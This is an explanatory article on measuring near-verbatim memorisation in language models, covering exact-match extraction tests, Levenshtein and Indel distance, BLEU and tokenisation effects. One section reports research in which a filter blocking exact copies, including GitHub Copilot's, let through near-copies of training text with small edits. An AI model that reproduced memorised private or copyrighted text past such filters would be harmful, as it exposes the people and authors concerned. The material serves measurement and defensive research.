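# Measuring near-verbatim memorisation in language models with edit distance

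## What an exact-match test of memorisation counts

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large collection of text such as web pages, books and computer code. Most of its output is new, but given the opening of a software licence or a popular novel, it may continue with the original, word for word or nearly so. Researchers call this memorisation. They usually count a passage as memorised only if the model reproduces it exactly. A looser measurement also counts copies with small changes, as measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

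### Tokens and greedy decoding

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. These are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a longer text, the software picks one token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

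Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so a given prompt always leads to the same output. Many commercial products instead draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from only the few dozen most probable tokens (top-k sampling), so their outputs vary from run to run.

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks fast as the continuation gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that if a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.5%. So a model that regularly outputs one particular 50-token text must be close to certain at almost every step. In ordinary prose, several words could come next at most points, so such certainty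 is unusual unless the model has memorised the text.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a training text if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) encode that text, so that the model gives it unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output text it has memorised. Researchers mostly study memorisation through extraction because it is easier to compare a training text with an output than with several billion weights.

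If a passage can be extracted from a model, the model has memorised it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that extracted text must be in the model's parameters because "there is nowhere else it could be." But a model may also have memorised text that a test fails to extract. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with 6 billion parameters with passages from its own training data, using a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. They could extract 33% of the passages with 50 tokens of context, and 65% with 450 tokens and the same weights. A failed extraction may therefore mean only that the prompt was too short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make it a rule of interpretation in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that failing the test is not evidence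 against memorisation.

### The standard test

Carlini and colleagues also gave the test its most widely used form. They call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows some *k*-token prompt in the training data and the model produces it from that prompt by greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

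In practice researchers usually proceed as follows.

1. Take a passage of 100 consecutive tokens from the training data.
2. Split it into a prefix (the first 50 tokens) and a target suffix (the last 50).
3. Prompt the model with the prefix alone and generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare the output with the target suffix. Score 1 if all 50 tokens match, and 0 otherwise.

The average over many passages is the extraction rate. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call the procedure discoverable extraction and note that some researchers use prefixes of up to 500 tokens, while others use a prefix and a suffix of 32 tokens each. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens came to about 25 words, which most researchers consider long enough to make a lucky guess unlikely. The test suits models that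 only continue a text. A chatbot may reply to the prefix instead of continuing it, so a score of 0 from a chatbot is harder to interpret.

### Why researchers settled on exact matches

The test needs only one generation per passage. Even so, Carlini and colleagues estimated that running every passage of an 800-gigabyte training set through their largest model would take more than 30 years on a single graphics processor. They tested random samples of about 50,000 passages instead, which took a few hours. A method that needed a hundred outputs per passage would have taken a hundred times as long.

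An exact-match test is also unambiguous. Two laboratories that test the same model on the same passages should get the same memorisation rate, and neither has to justify a similarity threshold.

Third, exact matches are easy to look up in an entire corpus with a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in a text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, explain it with the word "banana". Its suffixes, sorted alphabetically, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", and the array stores only their starting positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3). Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of some suffix, so a program can find it by checking the middle of the sorted list, discarding the wrong half, and repeating. In a text of a trillion tokens this takes about 40 comparisons. Lee and colleagues built such an index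 for C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web text, in under 12 hours on one large machine.

With an index like this, researchers can check outputs without knowing in advance which passage to expect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and searched for stretches of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. Depending on the model, they counted between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output tokens as memorised. They knew of looser definitions but used verbatim matching because it scales to large datasets. An alphabetical index suits verbatim matching because it groups texts that begin identically. A copy with a different first word is in another part of the list, even if the rest is identical.

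Searching the whole corpus can also change the result for a prompted passage. For passages that occurred about 100 times in the training data, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, while 32.6% occurred somewhere in the data. The standard test, which compares each output only with the expected suffix, therefore missed about half of the exact copies.

### One comma

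Suppose a model's training data contains a story about a harbour office that kept two ledgers, and that the target suffix is the passage below. (The story is invented. Counting each word and each punctuation mark as one token, the suffix has exactly 50.)

> The second listed the ships that the office had expected and that never came, and only one clerk had the key to it. He wrote in pencil, because sometimes a ship arrived after all, years late, and he liked to rub out the name.

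The model, given the prefix, outputs this:

> The second listed the ships that the office had expected but that never came, and only one clerk had the key to it. He wrote in pencil because sometimes a ship arrived years late, and he liked to rub out the name.

If a model reproduces a 50-token passage from its training data but changes one comma to a semicolon, 49 of the 50 tokens match. An exact-match test still scores the output 0 rather than 1, just as it would score unrelated text 0.

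Real outputs fail in this way too. Carlini and colleagues looked at passages that their largest model failed to reproduce despite thousands of copies in the training data. Many of the outputs were mostly correct and differed only in characters that did not affect the meaning. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, repeated the Carlini experiment with a looser criterion, a cutoff on a standard score for overlapping word sequences. In the worst case, the number of memorised passages doubled. However, they had picked the cutoff by looking at examples and warned that it might count too much as well as too little, so some of the doubling could be an artefact of the cutoff.

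### Two separate reasons for undercounting

The harbour example fails because the test requires an exact match. The standard test also checks only one output per prompt, which would be a weakness even if it ignored the semicolon.

Hayes and colleagues give a clear example from Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For the first 36 tokens of a 50-token target suffix, the correct token was also the model's most probable one. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the output then diverged from the training text. If it had chosen the correct token at that step, every remaining token of the suffix would again have been the model's most probable one. The standard test scores this passage 0, even though the model produces the entire suffix 16.2% of the time under top-k sampling.

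The greedy output differed from the target by 16% of its tokens, so a rule that allowed one edit in ten would also have rejected it. Measuring the target's probability, as well as checking whether greedy decoding produces it, addresses this kind of miss.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured both effects on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The standard test, which counts a passage only if greedy decoding reproduces its 50-token suffix exactly, gave an extraction rate of 0.61%. When they kept greedy decoding but accepted outputs within five edits of the suffix, the rate rose to 1.62%. When they required an exact match but counted every passage that the model would reproduce at least once in a thousand samples, it was at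 least 1.42%. With both changes it was at least 2.57%, more than four times the original rate. A looser test could also count text that any good model would predict. To check for this, the researchers ran the same procedure on Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff, and the rates stayed close to zero.

For this model and this kind of text, requiring an exact match and checking only one output each cause the standard test to miss more memorised passages than it finds. The proportions may well differ for other models or kinds of text.

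Undercounting has practical consequences because developers report these rates when they release models. A medical note with one comma changed still discloses all the private information in the original. Copyright infringement may not require an exact copy either. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on The New York Times's 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI notes that some interpretations of US law require a copy to be "close to identical" to the original. In 2026, a Munich court found that Suno, a company whose model generates songs, had infringed copyright in several ways, including "reproduction through memorisation in the model". According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, formats that discard some detail but keep a recognisable copy.

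### The first use of edit distance

The relaxed criterion comes from the same 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues that introduced the suffix array to this field. It began as a way to clean data by removing web documents that were almost the same as others, such as advertisements that differed only in a city name. Lee and colleagues calculated edit similarity, which is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text, and treated candidate pairs above 0.8 as duplicates.

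They then applied the same cutoff to language model outputs. They prompted a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the first 32 tokens of a document and counted the output if its edit similarity to the true continuation was above 0.8, which allows fewer than one edit for every five tokens. More than 40% of outputs passed when they had trained the model on the original, uncleaned data and took the prompts from training documents with near-duplicates.

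That figure is not comparable with the rates above because the prompts were shorter, the model had seen the documents in several versions, and Lee and colleagues sampled from the 50 most probable tokens, whereas the later standard test uses greedy decoding. The figure also combines exact and near copies, so it does not show how much the looser criterion added. Lee and colleagues used the cutoff to score one experiment. A year later, Ippolito and colleagues credited them with it and restated it as a general definition, under which an output is memorised if it lies within some chosen edit distance of the prompt's true continuation in the training data.

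## The small differences that make an exact match fail

The output in the harbour example fails an exact match because it has "but" instead of "and", lacks the comma after "pencil" and leaves out "after all". Real models make the same kinds of change. The table lists the common ones, mostly with examples from two papers. Ippolito and colleagues studied software that blocks exact copies. In their 2026 work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues compared outputs with books and Wikipedia articles.

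| Kind of change | Expected text | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Fish and Wildlife | Fish and Wildife | Ippolito and colleagues |
| Capitals | as published by | AS published by | Ippolito and colleagues |
| Punctuation | parrot and swan | parrot, and swan | Cooper and colleagues |
| Hyphen | honey-comb | honeycomb | Cooper and colleagues |
| Space | money— that | money—that | Cooper and colleagues |
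| Tab | (tab) return y; | (four spaces) return y; | Invented |
| Symbol for a word | and | & | Ippolito and colleagues |
| Singular or plural | The claim may be used | The claims may be used | Ippolito and colleagues |
| Different word | Executive Committee | Award Committee | Cooper and colleagues |
| Dropped words | arrived after all, years late | arrived years late | Harbour example |
| Edition | colour | color | Invented |

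Most of these changes do not affect the meaning. "Award Committee" is an exception because it misnames the body that oversees an Academy Award.

Sometimes the mistake is in the training text. The copy of *The Great Gatsby* that Cooper and colleagues used has "whe" for "when" in one sentence. The closest output from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has "when" and otherwise matches the target. An exact-match test rejects it because of this one-letter difference.

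A dropped token disrupts a position-by-position comparison more than a changed one. In the harbour output, "but" replaces "and", and the next 18 tokens still line up with the original. Then the comma after "pencil" is missing, so every later token comes one place too early. After "after all" and its comma are dropped, the rest comes four places too early. No token after "pencil" matches the original at the same position, although almost all of them are present and in the right order.

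The standard test generates exactly 50 tokens, so an output that skips one token of the passage also runs one token past the end of the target. When Llama 2 70B output "honeycomb" for "honey-comb" in a passage from *Winnie the Pooh*, Cooper and colleagues counted two edits, the missing hyphen and an extra line break at the end. Added punctuation instead pushes the last words of the passage out of the comparison.

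### Identical text, different tokens

Two texts can match character for character but still differ in their tokens. Most language models split text into tokens by byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, a byte-pair tokeniser starts from single bytes (for English, single characters) and repeatedly merges the pair of tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. It then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so it always produces the same tokens for a given text.

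A model can generate the same text as the original but split it into different tokens than the tokeniser would. Suppose the vocabulary has a token for " memorized", including the leading space, and also has tokens for " memor" and "ized". The tokeniser always turns the word into the single token, but a model can output the two shorter tokens, and a reader sees the same word. In a token-by-token comparison, this produces a mismatch and shifts every later token one position back.

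A string of *n* characters can be split into tokens in at most 2^(*n*−1) ways, because there are *n* − 1 places to cut it. For the ten characters of " memorized", that is 512. The real number is smaller because every piece has to be in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the text. The most extreme split is the character-level one, in which every character is its own token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares this split with others.

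Alternative splits probably explain few failed matches. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a standard language model gives every possible token sequence some probability, but that non-standard ones typically get little. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that a text's standard split was the most probable, and that its probability was very close to the total over all splits. Those tests did not include larger models, but memorised passages should be even less prone to alternative splits than ordinary text, because a model normally sees its training data only in the standard split.

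Careless cutting of a passage into prefix and suffix can force a non-standard token split. If a tester cuts the raw text after "memor", the model has to continue with "ized", whereas the tokeniser would have made the whole word one token. It is better to tokenise the whole passage first and then cut between tokens. The cut may still fall inside a word, since many tokens are only parts of words. In one Wikipedia passage that Cooper and colleagues tested, the prefix ends in a quotation mark and the letter "b", and the target suffix begins with "rought". This does no harm if the tester passes the tokens themselves to the model, but if the prefix is passed as text, the software tokenises it again and may split its last word differently.

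A tester can remove the problem by converting the output back to text and tokenising it again, or by comparing characters. A related problem remains under either method, because 50 tokens is not a fixed amount of text. Ippolito and colleagues note that a passage in capitals takes many more tokens than the same passage in lower case, so they measured some of their outputs in words. They also found that the tokeniser of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, splits non-English phrases into many more tokens than English ones because its vocabulary comes from English text. A 50-token match in German may therefore be a much shorter copy than a 50-token match in English. Matches of 50 tokens may also differ in length between two models with different tokenisers, even on the same book.

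### A filter that blocked exact copies

The first detailed evidence on near-copies came from a study of a filter that blocks exact copies. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had an option to hide any suggestion that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues wanted to know what such a filter would miss. GitHub had not published Copilot's training data or the details of its filter, so the researchers built a stricter filter and tested it on GPT-Neo, whose training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public.

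As the model generates each token, their filter checks whether that token and the nine before it form a sequence on a stored list. If they do, the filter rejects the token and tries the next most probable one. The list held every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the Pile. The researchers stored it in a 1.6-gigabyte Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but wrongly flags a small share of others, in this case about 1%.

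They then gave the models 50-token prefixes from 30,000 passages in the Pile and generated the next 50 tokens by greedy decoding. Some of the passages occurred only a few times in the Pile and others more than a hundred times. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so they were not on the list.

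The filter removed almost all memorisation by the standard test, but most outputs got past it with fewer than five of their 50 tokens changed, and many were still recognisable copies. The model wrote "Wildife" when the filter blocked "Wildlife", and "claims" when it blocked "claim". In the name of a district, it wrote "quarter" instead of "Quarter". When the filter blocked a word that was a single token, the model sometimes built a similar word from shorter tokens, such as "Activ" and "ities" in place of "Activity".

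These examples show which alternatives were next most likely, but not how often a model makes such changes without a filter. Some are also weak evidence of memorisation. In a random sample of the filtered outputs that were closest to the original, most were repetitive text or lists of numbers. One was a list counting up from 293, with a few digits wrong. A model can continue such a list without having seen it.

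Ippolito and colleagues also gave Copilot text that occurs many times in the Pile, with its own filter switched on. Several suggestions with small errors got through. In a common software licence, "redistribute" lost its last letter, and "as" and "or" appeared in capitals. In a piece of code, the name "MetadataBearer" became "MetadataBear". In another, only the blank space between names and values changed. This surprised the researchers because, according to GitHub's documentation, the filter ignored spaces. They suspected that Copilot had replaced tabs with space characters. Copilot and general language models also produced near-copies when given restyled prompts.

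The Copilot examples show that near-copies occur in a commercial product, but the researchers did not report how often. The filter hides exact copies, so any memorised suggestion that a user sees must differ from the original.

### Counting near-copies with BLEU

To find out how common near-copies are without any filter, Ippolito and colleagues measured similarity with BLEU, a score developed to compare machine translations with human ones. It is based on the short sequences of words that two texts share.

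1. Count what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference text. A word counts only as often as the reference contains it.
2. Do the same for sequences of two, three and four consecutive words.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root.
4. If the output is shorter than the reference, multiply by a penalty, *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* that of the output.

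A score of 1 means that the texts are identical, or very nearly so, and 0 that they have little or nothing in common.

The harbour output has 46 tokens, counting punctuation marks as words, and the target has 50. The target contains 45 of the output's 46 single tokens, 41 of its 45 pairs, 37 of its 44 sequences of three and 33 of its 43 sequences of four. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.87. Multiplying it by 0.92, the penalty for the missing tokens, gives a score of 0.80.

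Ippolito and colleagues counted an output as memorised if its BLEU score was above 0.75, so the harbour output would count. This rule at most doubled the number of passages counted as memorised, compared with exact matching. Because they applied it to unfiltered output, their result is much better evidence than the Copilot examples that models produce near-copies even without a filter.

The paper is inconsistent about the cutoff. An appendix describes it as deliberately high, reports that every inspected output above 0.75 was clearly memorised, and treats the count as a lower bound. The main text instead warns of overcounting. That warning is better founded, because inspecting an output can show that it resembles the source, but not whether a good model would have written something similar without having seen the source.

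BLEU also penalises a changed word more in the middle of a passage, where it breaks four of the four-word sequences, than at the very end, where it breaks only one. Because BLEU compares sequences of at most four words, putting a text's sentences in a different order lowers the score very little. The researchers calculated both BLEU and edit distance, but preferred BLEU mainly because it was more familiar to people who work on language models.

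### Where the variants come from

Some of the differences are plain errors, but others look like a different version of the same text. Cooper and colleagues found that near-copies of *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 typically differed in spelling, punctuation and minor points of syntax. In the "full of money" passage, the training copy has a stray space after a dash ("money— that"), which the closest output from Llama 2 70B leaves out. The version with the space had zero probability under the researchers' sampling method, so no number of attempts would have produced an exact match.

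They suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book, or may have learned from English in general that both forms are acceptable, but they did not test which is right. Two of their examples from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* fit the first explanation. Both passages are quotations, one from an essay by Joseph Addison and one from *Gulliver's Travels*, and the outputs differed from Woolf's text mainly in commas and semicolons. The quoted works are centuries old and exist in many editions, so other versions were probably in the training data.

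Several editions matter in this way only if a model combines what it learns from texts that are similar but not identical. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested this in *Mosaic Memory*. They generated 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted each one into a public-domain book ten times. One copy was the original. In each of the other nine, they replaced a set number of tokens, at different random positions, with plausible alternatives chosen using another model. They then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books.

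They measured memorisation by comparing the probability the model gave each original sequence with the probability a second model gave it, rather than by asking the model to reproduce the sequences. They then checked how well this comparison separated the 100 inserted sequences from 100 new ones. They report the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen inserted sequence scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

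| Copies in the training text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy, nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy, nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy | 0.59 |

Nine copies with 4 changed tokens had almost as much effect as nine exact ones, and even copies with about a third of their tokens replaced had a clear effect. If near-copies did not reinforce each other, the values in the second and third rows would be close to 0.59.

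*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a longer version of the study, repeated the experiment on four other models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. It also introduced a more intuitive scale, the number of exact copies that would have given the same AUC as each set of near-copies. In one run with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, one exact copy and nine near-copies had the same effect on AUC as 6.36 exact copies. Subtracting the exact copy leaves 5.36 for the nine near-copies, or about 0.6 of an exact copy each.

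Across the four models, a near-copy with 10 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy on memorisation, and one with 50 replaced had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect. Inserting tokens did less to weaken the effect, which was still 0.83 with one random token after every 20 original ones. When a tenth of all token pairs were in the wrong order, it fell further, to about 0.53. Matching wording mattered more than matching meaning, since replacing 10 tokens with random words instead of plausible ones lowered the effect only from 0.65 to 0.54.

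The 2026 study also tested whether near-copies make a passage easier to extract. The researchers prompted GPT-Neo 2.7B with the first half of each sequence and compared its continuation with the second half, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average score was 0.11 after a single exact copy, 0.20 after one exact copy and nine with 10 tokens replaced, and 0.34 after ten exact copies. The nine near-copies therefore raised the score about two fifths as much as nine more exact copies did. This supports the idea that a model pools several versions of a passage. But an average of 0.20 is far from a near-verbatim match, so the experiments do not show that pooling causes the stray commas and hyphens in a model's output.

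Near-duplicates are common enough to matter. In the Pile, the 2024 study found that almost 30% of the sequences that occur more than once also have a near-duplicate with at most four tokens replaced. For the 2026 version, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They took 100 sequences of 100 tokens, each occurring about 1,000 times, and estimated the number of near-duplicates by scanning 5% of the data and extrapolating. Besides its exact copies, each sequence had on average about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. They deliberately chose heavily repeated sequences, and expected a random sequence to have few near-duplicates. Many of the repeats come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which are almost identical except for the name and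 a few facts.

Removing only exact repeats does not get rid of these variants. Developers often delete any stretch of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Shilov and colleagues estimated that doing so would still leave the same heavily repeated sequences with an average of about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits.

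## Computing edit distance between generated and training text

The last sentence of *The Great Gatsby* begins "So we beat on, boats against the current". Suppose that a model reproduces it without the comma and that a test compares eight tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | So | we | beat | on | , | boats | against | the |
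| Output | So | we | beat | on | boats | against | the | current |

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The last four positions differ here, so the Hamming distance is 4.

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Deleting the comma from the target and inserting "current" at the end produces the output, so the distance is 2. The distance is the same in both directions, because a deletion in one direction is an insertion in the other.

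The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced this distance in 1965, in work on error-correcting codes. "Edit distance" usually means Levenshtein distance, but the term also covers versions with other operations or weights. Some, for example, count swapping two neighbouring tokens as one edit instead of two.

In a longer passage, the two distances can differ much more. If a model drops the first token of a 50-token suffix and reproduces the rest perfectly, up to 50 positions differ, but the Levenshtein distance is only 2.

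### Levenshtein distance never exceeds Hamming distance

The Hamming distance between two sequences of the same length is the number of positions where their tokens differ. Substituting the token at each of those positions turns one sequence into the other. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of edits that does this, so it can't be larger than the Hamming distance.

Every output within a tolerance of ε by Hamming distance is also within ε by Levenshtein distance. Cooper and colleagues prove this in their work on near-verbatim extraction, and also show that exactly the same outputs are within ε by both distances when ε is 0 or 1. At ε = 0, only the exact copy qualifies. At ε = 1, a single insertion or deletion would change the length, so a single edit between sequences of equal length must be a substitution, which Hamming distance also counts as 1.

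When ε is 2 or more, Levenshtein distance can accept more sequences than Hamming distance. For example, if all the tokens in a sequence are different and the first one moves to the end, every position changes, but one deletion and one insertion undo the move. In a comparison on *Winnie the Pooh*, Cooper and colleagues found fewer near-copies with Hamming distance than with Levenshtein distance.

For equal-length texts, then, a tolerance of one edit allows a changed word but never a dropped comma.

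### Finding the smallest number of edits

Two edits that work for the Gatsby example are easy to find, but a program also has to establish that fewer would not work. Two eight-token texts can be aligned in 265,729 ways if each step deletes a token, inserts one, or pairs a token from one text with a token from the other. *The String-to-String Correction Problem* (Wagner and Fischer, 1974) gives a method that avoids trying them all. Researchers in several fields independently found essentially the same method between 1968 and 1975.

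The method solves the problem for short beginnings of the two texts and builds up from there. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* tokens of the target and the first *j* tokens of the output. If one of the beginnings is empty, the answer is obvious:

- *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, because all *i* target tokens have to go.
- *D*(0, *j*) = *j*, because all *j* output tokens have to be inserted.

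In every other case, the cheapest solution ends in one of three ways. It deletes the last target token, inserts the last output token, or pairs the two, which is free if they are the same and costs one substitution if they are not. Each option adds its cost to a distance that the program already knows:

*D*(*i*, *j*) = the smallest of

- *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1 (delete)
- *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1 (insert)
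- *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c* (pair), where *c* is 0 if the two tokens match and 1 if they don't.

In the Gatsby example, both texts start with "So we beat on". A shared beginning never affects the distance, so the table covers only the last four tokens of each. The rows are target tokens and the columns are output tokens.

| | (nothing) | boats | against | the | current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
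| **(nothing)** | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **,** | **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **boats** | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **against** | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| **the** | 4 | 3 | 2 | **1** | **2** |

The program fills in the table row by row. In the cell where "boats" meets "boats", the tokens match, so pairing them adds no edits and the cell takes the value 1 from its upper-left neighbour. In the bottom right corner, "the" and "current" don't match. Deleting would give 3 + 1 = 4, inserting 1 + 1 = 2, and substituting 2 + 1 = 3. The cell takes the smallest value, 2, which is the edit distance between the two texts.

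The bold numbers show where the edits are. The first step goes straight down, which deletes the comma. Three diagonal steps match "boats", "against" and "the" in the two texts, and the last step goes right, which inserts "current". A program that needs only the distance can discard each row once it has filled in the next one.

### Skipping most of the table

Comparing two 50-token texts takes a table of 51 × 51 = 2,601 cells. If the test accepts at most five edits, most of those cells are irrelevant.

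The value in row *i* and column *j* is at least the difference between *i* and *j*, because turning *i* tokens into *j* takes at least that many insertions or deletions. Values never fall along a route through the table, because a step can add edits but never remove them. A route that goes more than ε cells from the main diagonal therefore ends with a value above ε.

In 1985 the computer scientist Esko Ukkonen used this fact to limit the calculation to a diagonal strip, now known as Ukkonen's band. The band has at most 2ε + 1 cells in each row, and the program assigns an infinite distance to every cell outside it. With ε = 5, this leaves 531 of the 2,601 cells. When the texts have the same length, a narrower band is enough, because a route that moves *d* cells away from the diagonal needs another *d* edits to return. With five edits, a route can move at most two cells away, which leaves 249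 cells.

The band gives the exact distance if it is at most ε. Otherwise it shows only that the distance is larger.

The program can also stop early if every value in a row is above ε, because every route has to pass through that row. If it reaches the last row, it still has to check the value in the corner. In the Gatsby table, every row contains a 0 or a 1, so with ε = 1 the program never stops early, but the output fails because the value in the corner is 2.

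For a single output these savings hardly matter, because running the model takes far more computing time than comparing the texts. They matter more when a program checks many candidate outputs or when the texts are long. For two texts of 100,000 tokens, the full table would have ten billion cells.

### Why a dropped comma costs two edits

In the Gatsby example, the model made one mistake, but the distance is 2. The word "current" comes next in the novel and counts as an edit only because the target stops at "the".

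When a test cuts the generated and training texts to the same number of tokens, a dropped token counts as two edits, as when a model writes "honeycomb" for "honey-comb". An added token also counts as two, but a replaced token counts as one. If a model drops one token and adds another in the same passage, the lengths balance and the total is still two.

The harbour example shows how much this can matter. The printed output is five edits from its target but four tokens shorter. In a standard test the model would have generated four more tokens, which would normally raise the distance to nine. The same mistakes would then give a distance of 18% of the target's length instead of 10%.

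Hayes and colleagues give a real example from Pythia 12B. The training text places a Polish village "east" of Sierakowice, while the model's greedy output has "south-west". "South-west" takes three tokens instead of one, so the output stops two tokens earlier, just before the words "see History". Three of the five edits come from the wrong direction and two from the tokens missing at the end.

A tester can avoid the extra distance by generating a few more tokens than the target has and taking the lowest value in the last row of the table instead of the value in the corner. This gives the distance between the whole target and the closest-matching prefix of the output. In the Gatsby table, the lowest value in the last row is 1, for the output up to "the". The resulting distances are not comparable with published ones that use equal lengths. The test also becomes slightly more lenient, so a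 tester who compares the results with those for text the model has not seen needs to measure both the same way.

### Counts and shares

Two edits are 25% of an eight-token text but only 4% of a 50-token text. Even a single dropped comma exceeds a 10% limit in the shorter text, but not in the longer one.

A percentage limit on edits is strict for short texts. A 10% limit allows no edits in texts shorter than ten tokens, so for them it is the same as an exact-match test. When the two texts being compared are the same length, a dropped token counts as two edits, so the limit doesn't allow a dropped token in texts shorter than 20 tokens.

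A plain count of edits ignores passage length. Five edits are a small part of 50 tokens but more than half of eight. Counts work well when every passage has the same length, which is why Cooper and colleagues use them. When lengths vary, it is usually fairer to report edits as a share of passage length.

To express edit distance as a percentage, a tester has to choose which length to divide by. Hayes and colleagues describe dividing by the length of the longer text, as Lee and colleagues did in their work on duplicates, which keeps the result between 0 and 100%. Dividing by the length of the training passage can give more than 100% if the output is long, but it has the advantage that the number of edits allowed depends only on that passage. When the texts are the same length, both methods give the same result.

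### Charging two for a substitution

Indel distance is a variant that counts a substitution as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. It equals the combined length of the two texts minus twice the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. Wagner and Fischer pointed out that their method can find this subsequence as a special case.

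The two Gatsby texts share the seven tokens "So we beat on boats against the", so the Indel distance is 8 + 8 − 14 = 2. It equals the Levenshtein distance here because the shortest sequence of edits contains no substitutions.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used both distances to compare model outputs with the data that developers use to train a model after its initial training. They calculated Levenshtein similarity as Lee and colleagues did, as 1 minus the distance divided by the length of the longer text. For Indel similarity, they divided by the combined length of both texts instead. They counted an output as approximately memorised if its similarity was above 0.9.

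The same cutoff is more lenient with Indel similarity. For texts of equal length, a substitution lowers both scores by the same amount, because Indel distance counts it as two edits but Indel similarity divides by twice the length. An insertion or deletion lowers Indel similarity by half as much as Levenshtein similarity. The Gatsby output has a Levenshtein similarity of 0.75 and an Indel similarity of 0.875. In a 50-token comparison, five dropped tokens would normally give 0.80 and 0.90 respectively.

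### Tokens, characters or words

All of these distances except Hamming also work well on characters. Hamming distance needs texts of equal length, and two 50-token texts rarely have the same number of characters.

The table applies several methods to the Gatsby example. The middle column uses the full eight-token output. In the last column, the output stops at "the", which removes the effect of the cut. Levenshtein distances are divided by the length of the longer text, and Indel distances by the combined length of both texts.

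| Method | Full output | Output up to "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming, tokens | 4 of 8 (50%) | not defined |
| Levenshtein, tokens | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Indel, tokens | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
| Levenshtein, characters | 9 of 39 (23%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Indel, characters | 9 of 71 (13%) | 1 of 63 (2%) |
| Levenshtein, words without punctuation | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |

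One missing comma can therefore count as anything from no difference to a 50% difference. When distance is measured in characters, nearly all of it in the middle column comes from "current" and the space before it, which total eight characters. Dividing by the length of the target instead would change the 23% to 28%.

Three outputs from Pythia 12B that Hayes and colleagues scored both ways show the same effect in real text.

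| Difference from the training text | Tokens | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| "1984" instead of "1988", twice | 4% | 0.85% |
| "south-west" instead of "east", and the cut before "see History" | 10% | 11.11% |
| A section headed "Description" instead of "Distribution" | 12% | 9.82% |

(The paper prints the figures for the first two examples the wrong way round. Counting the edits in the texts gives the order shown here.)

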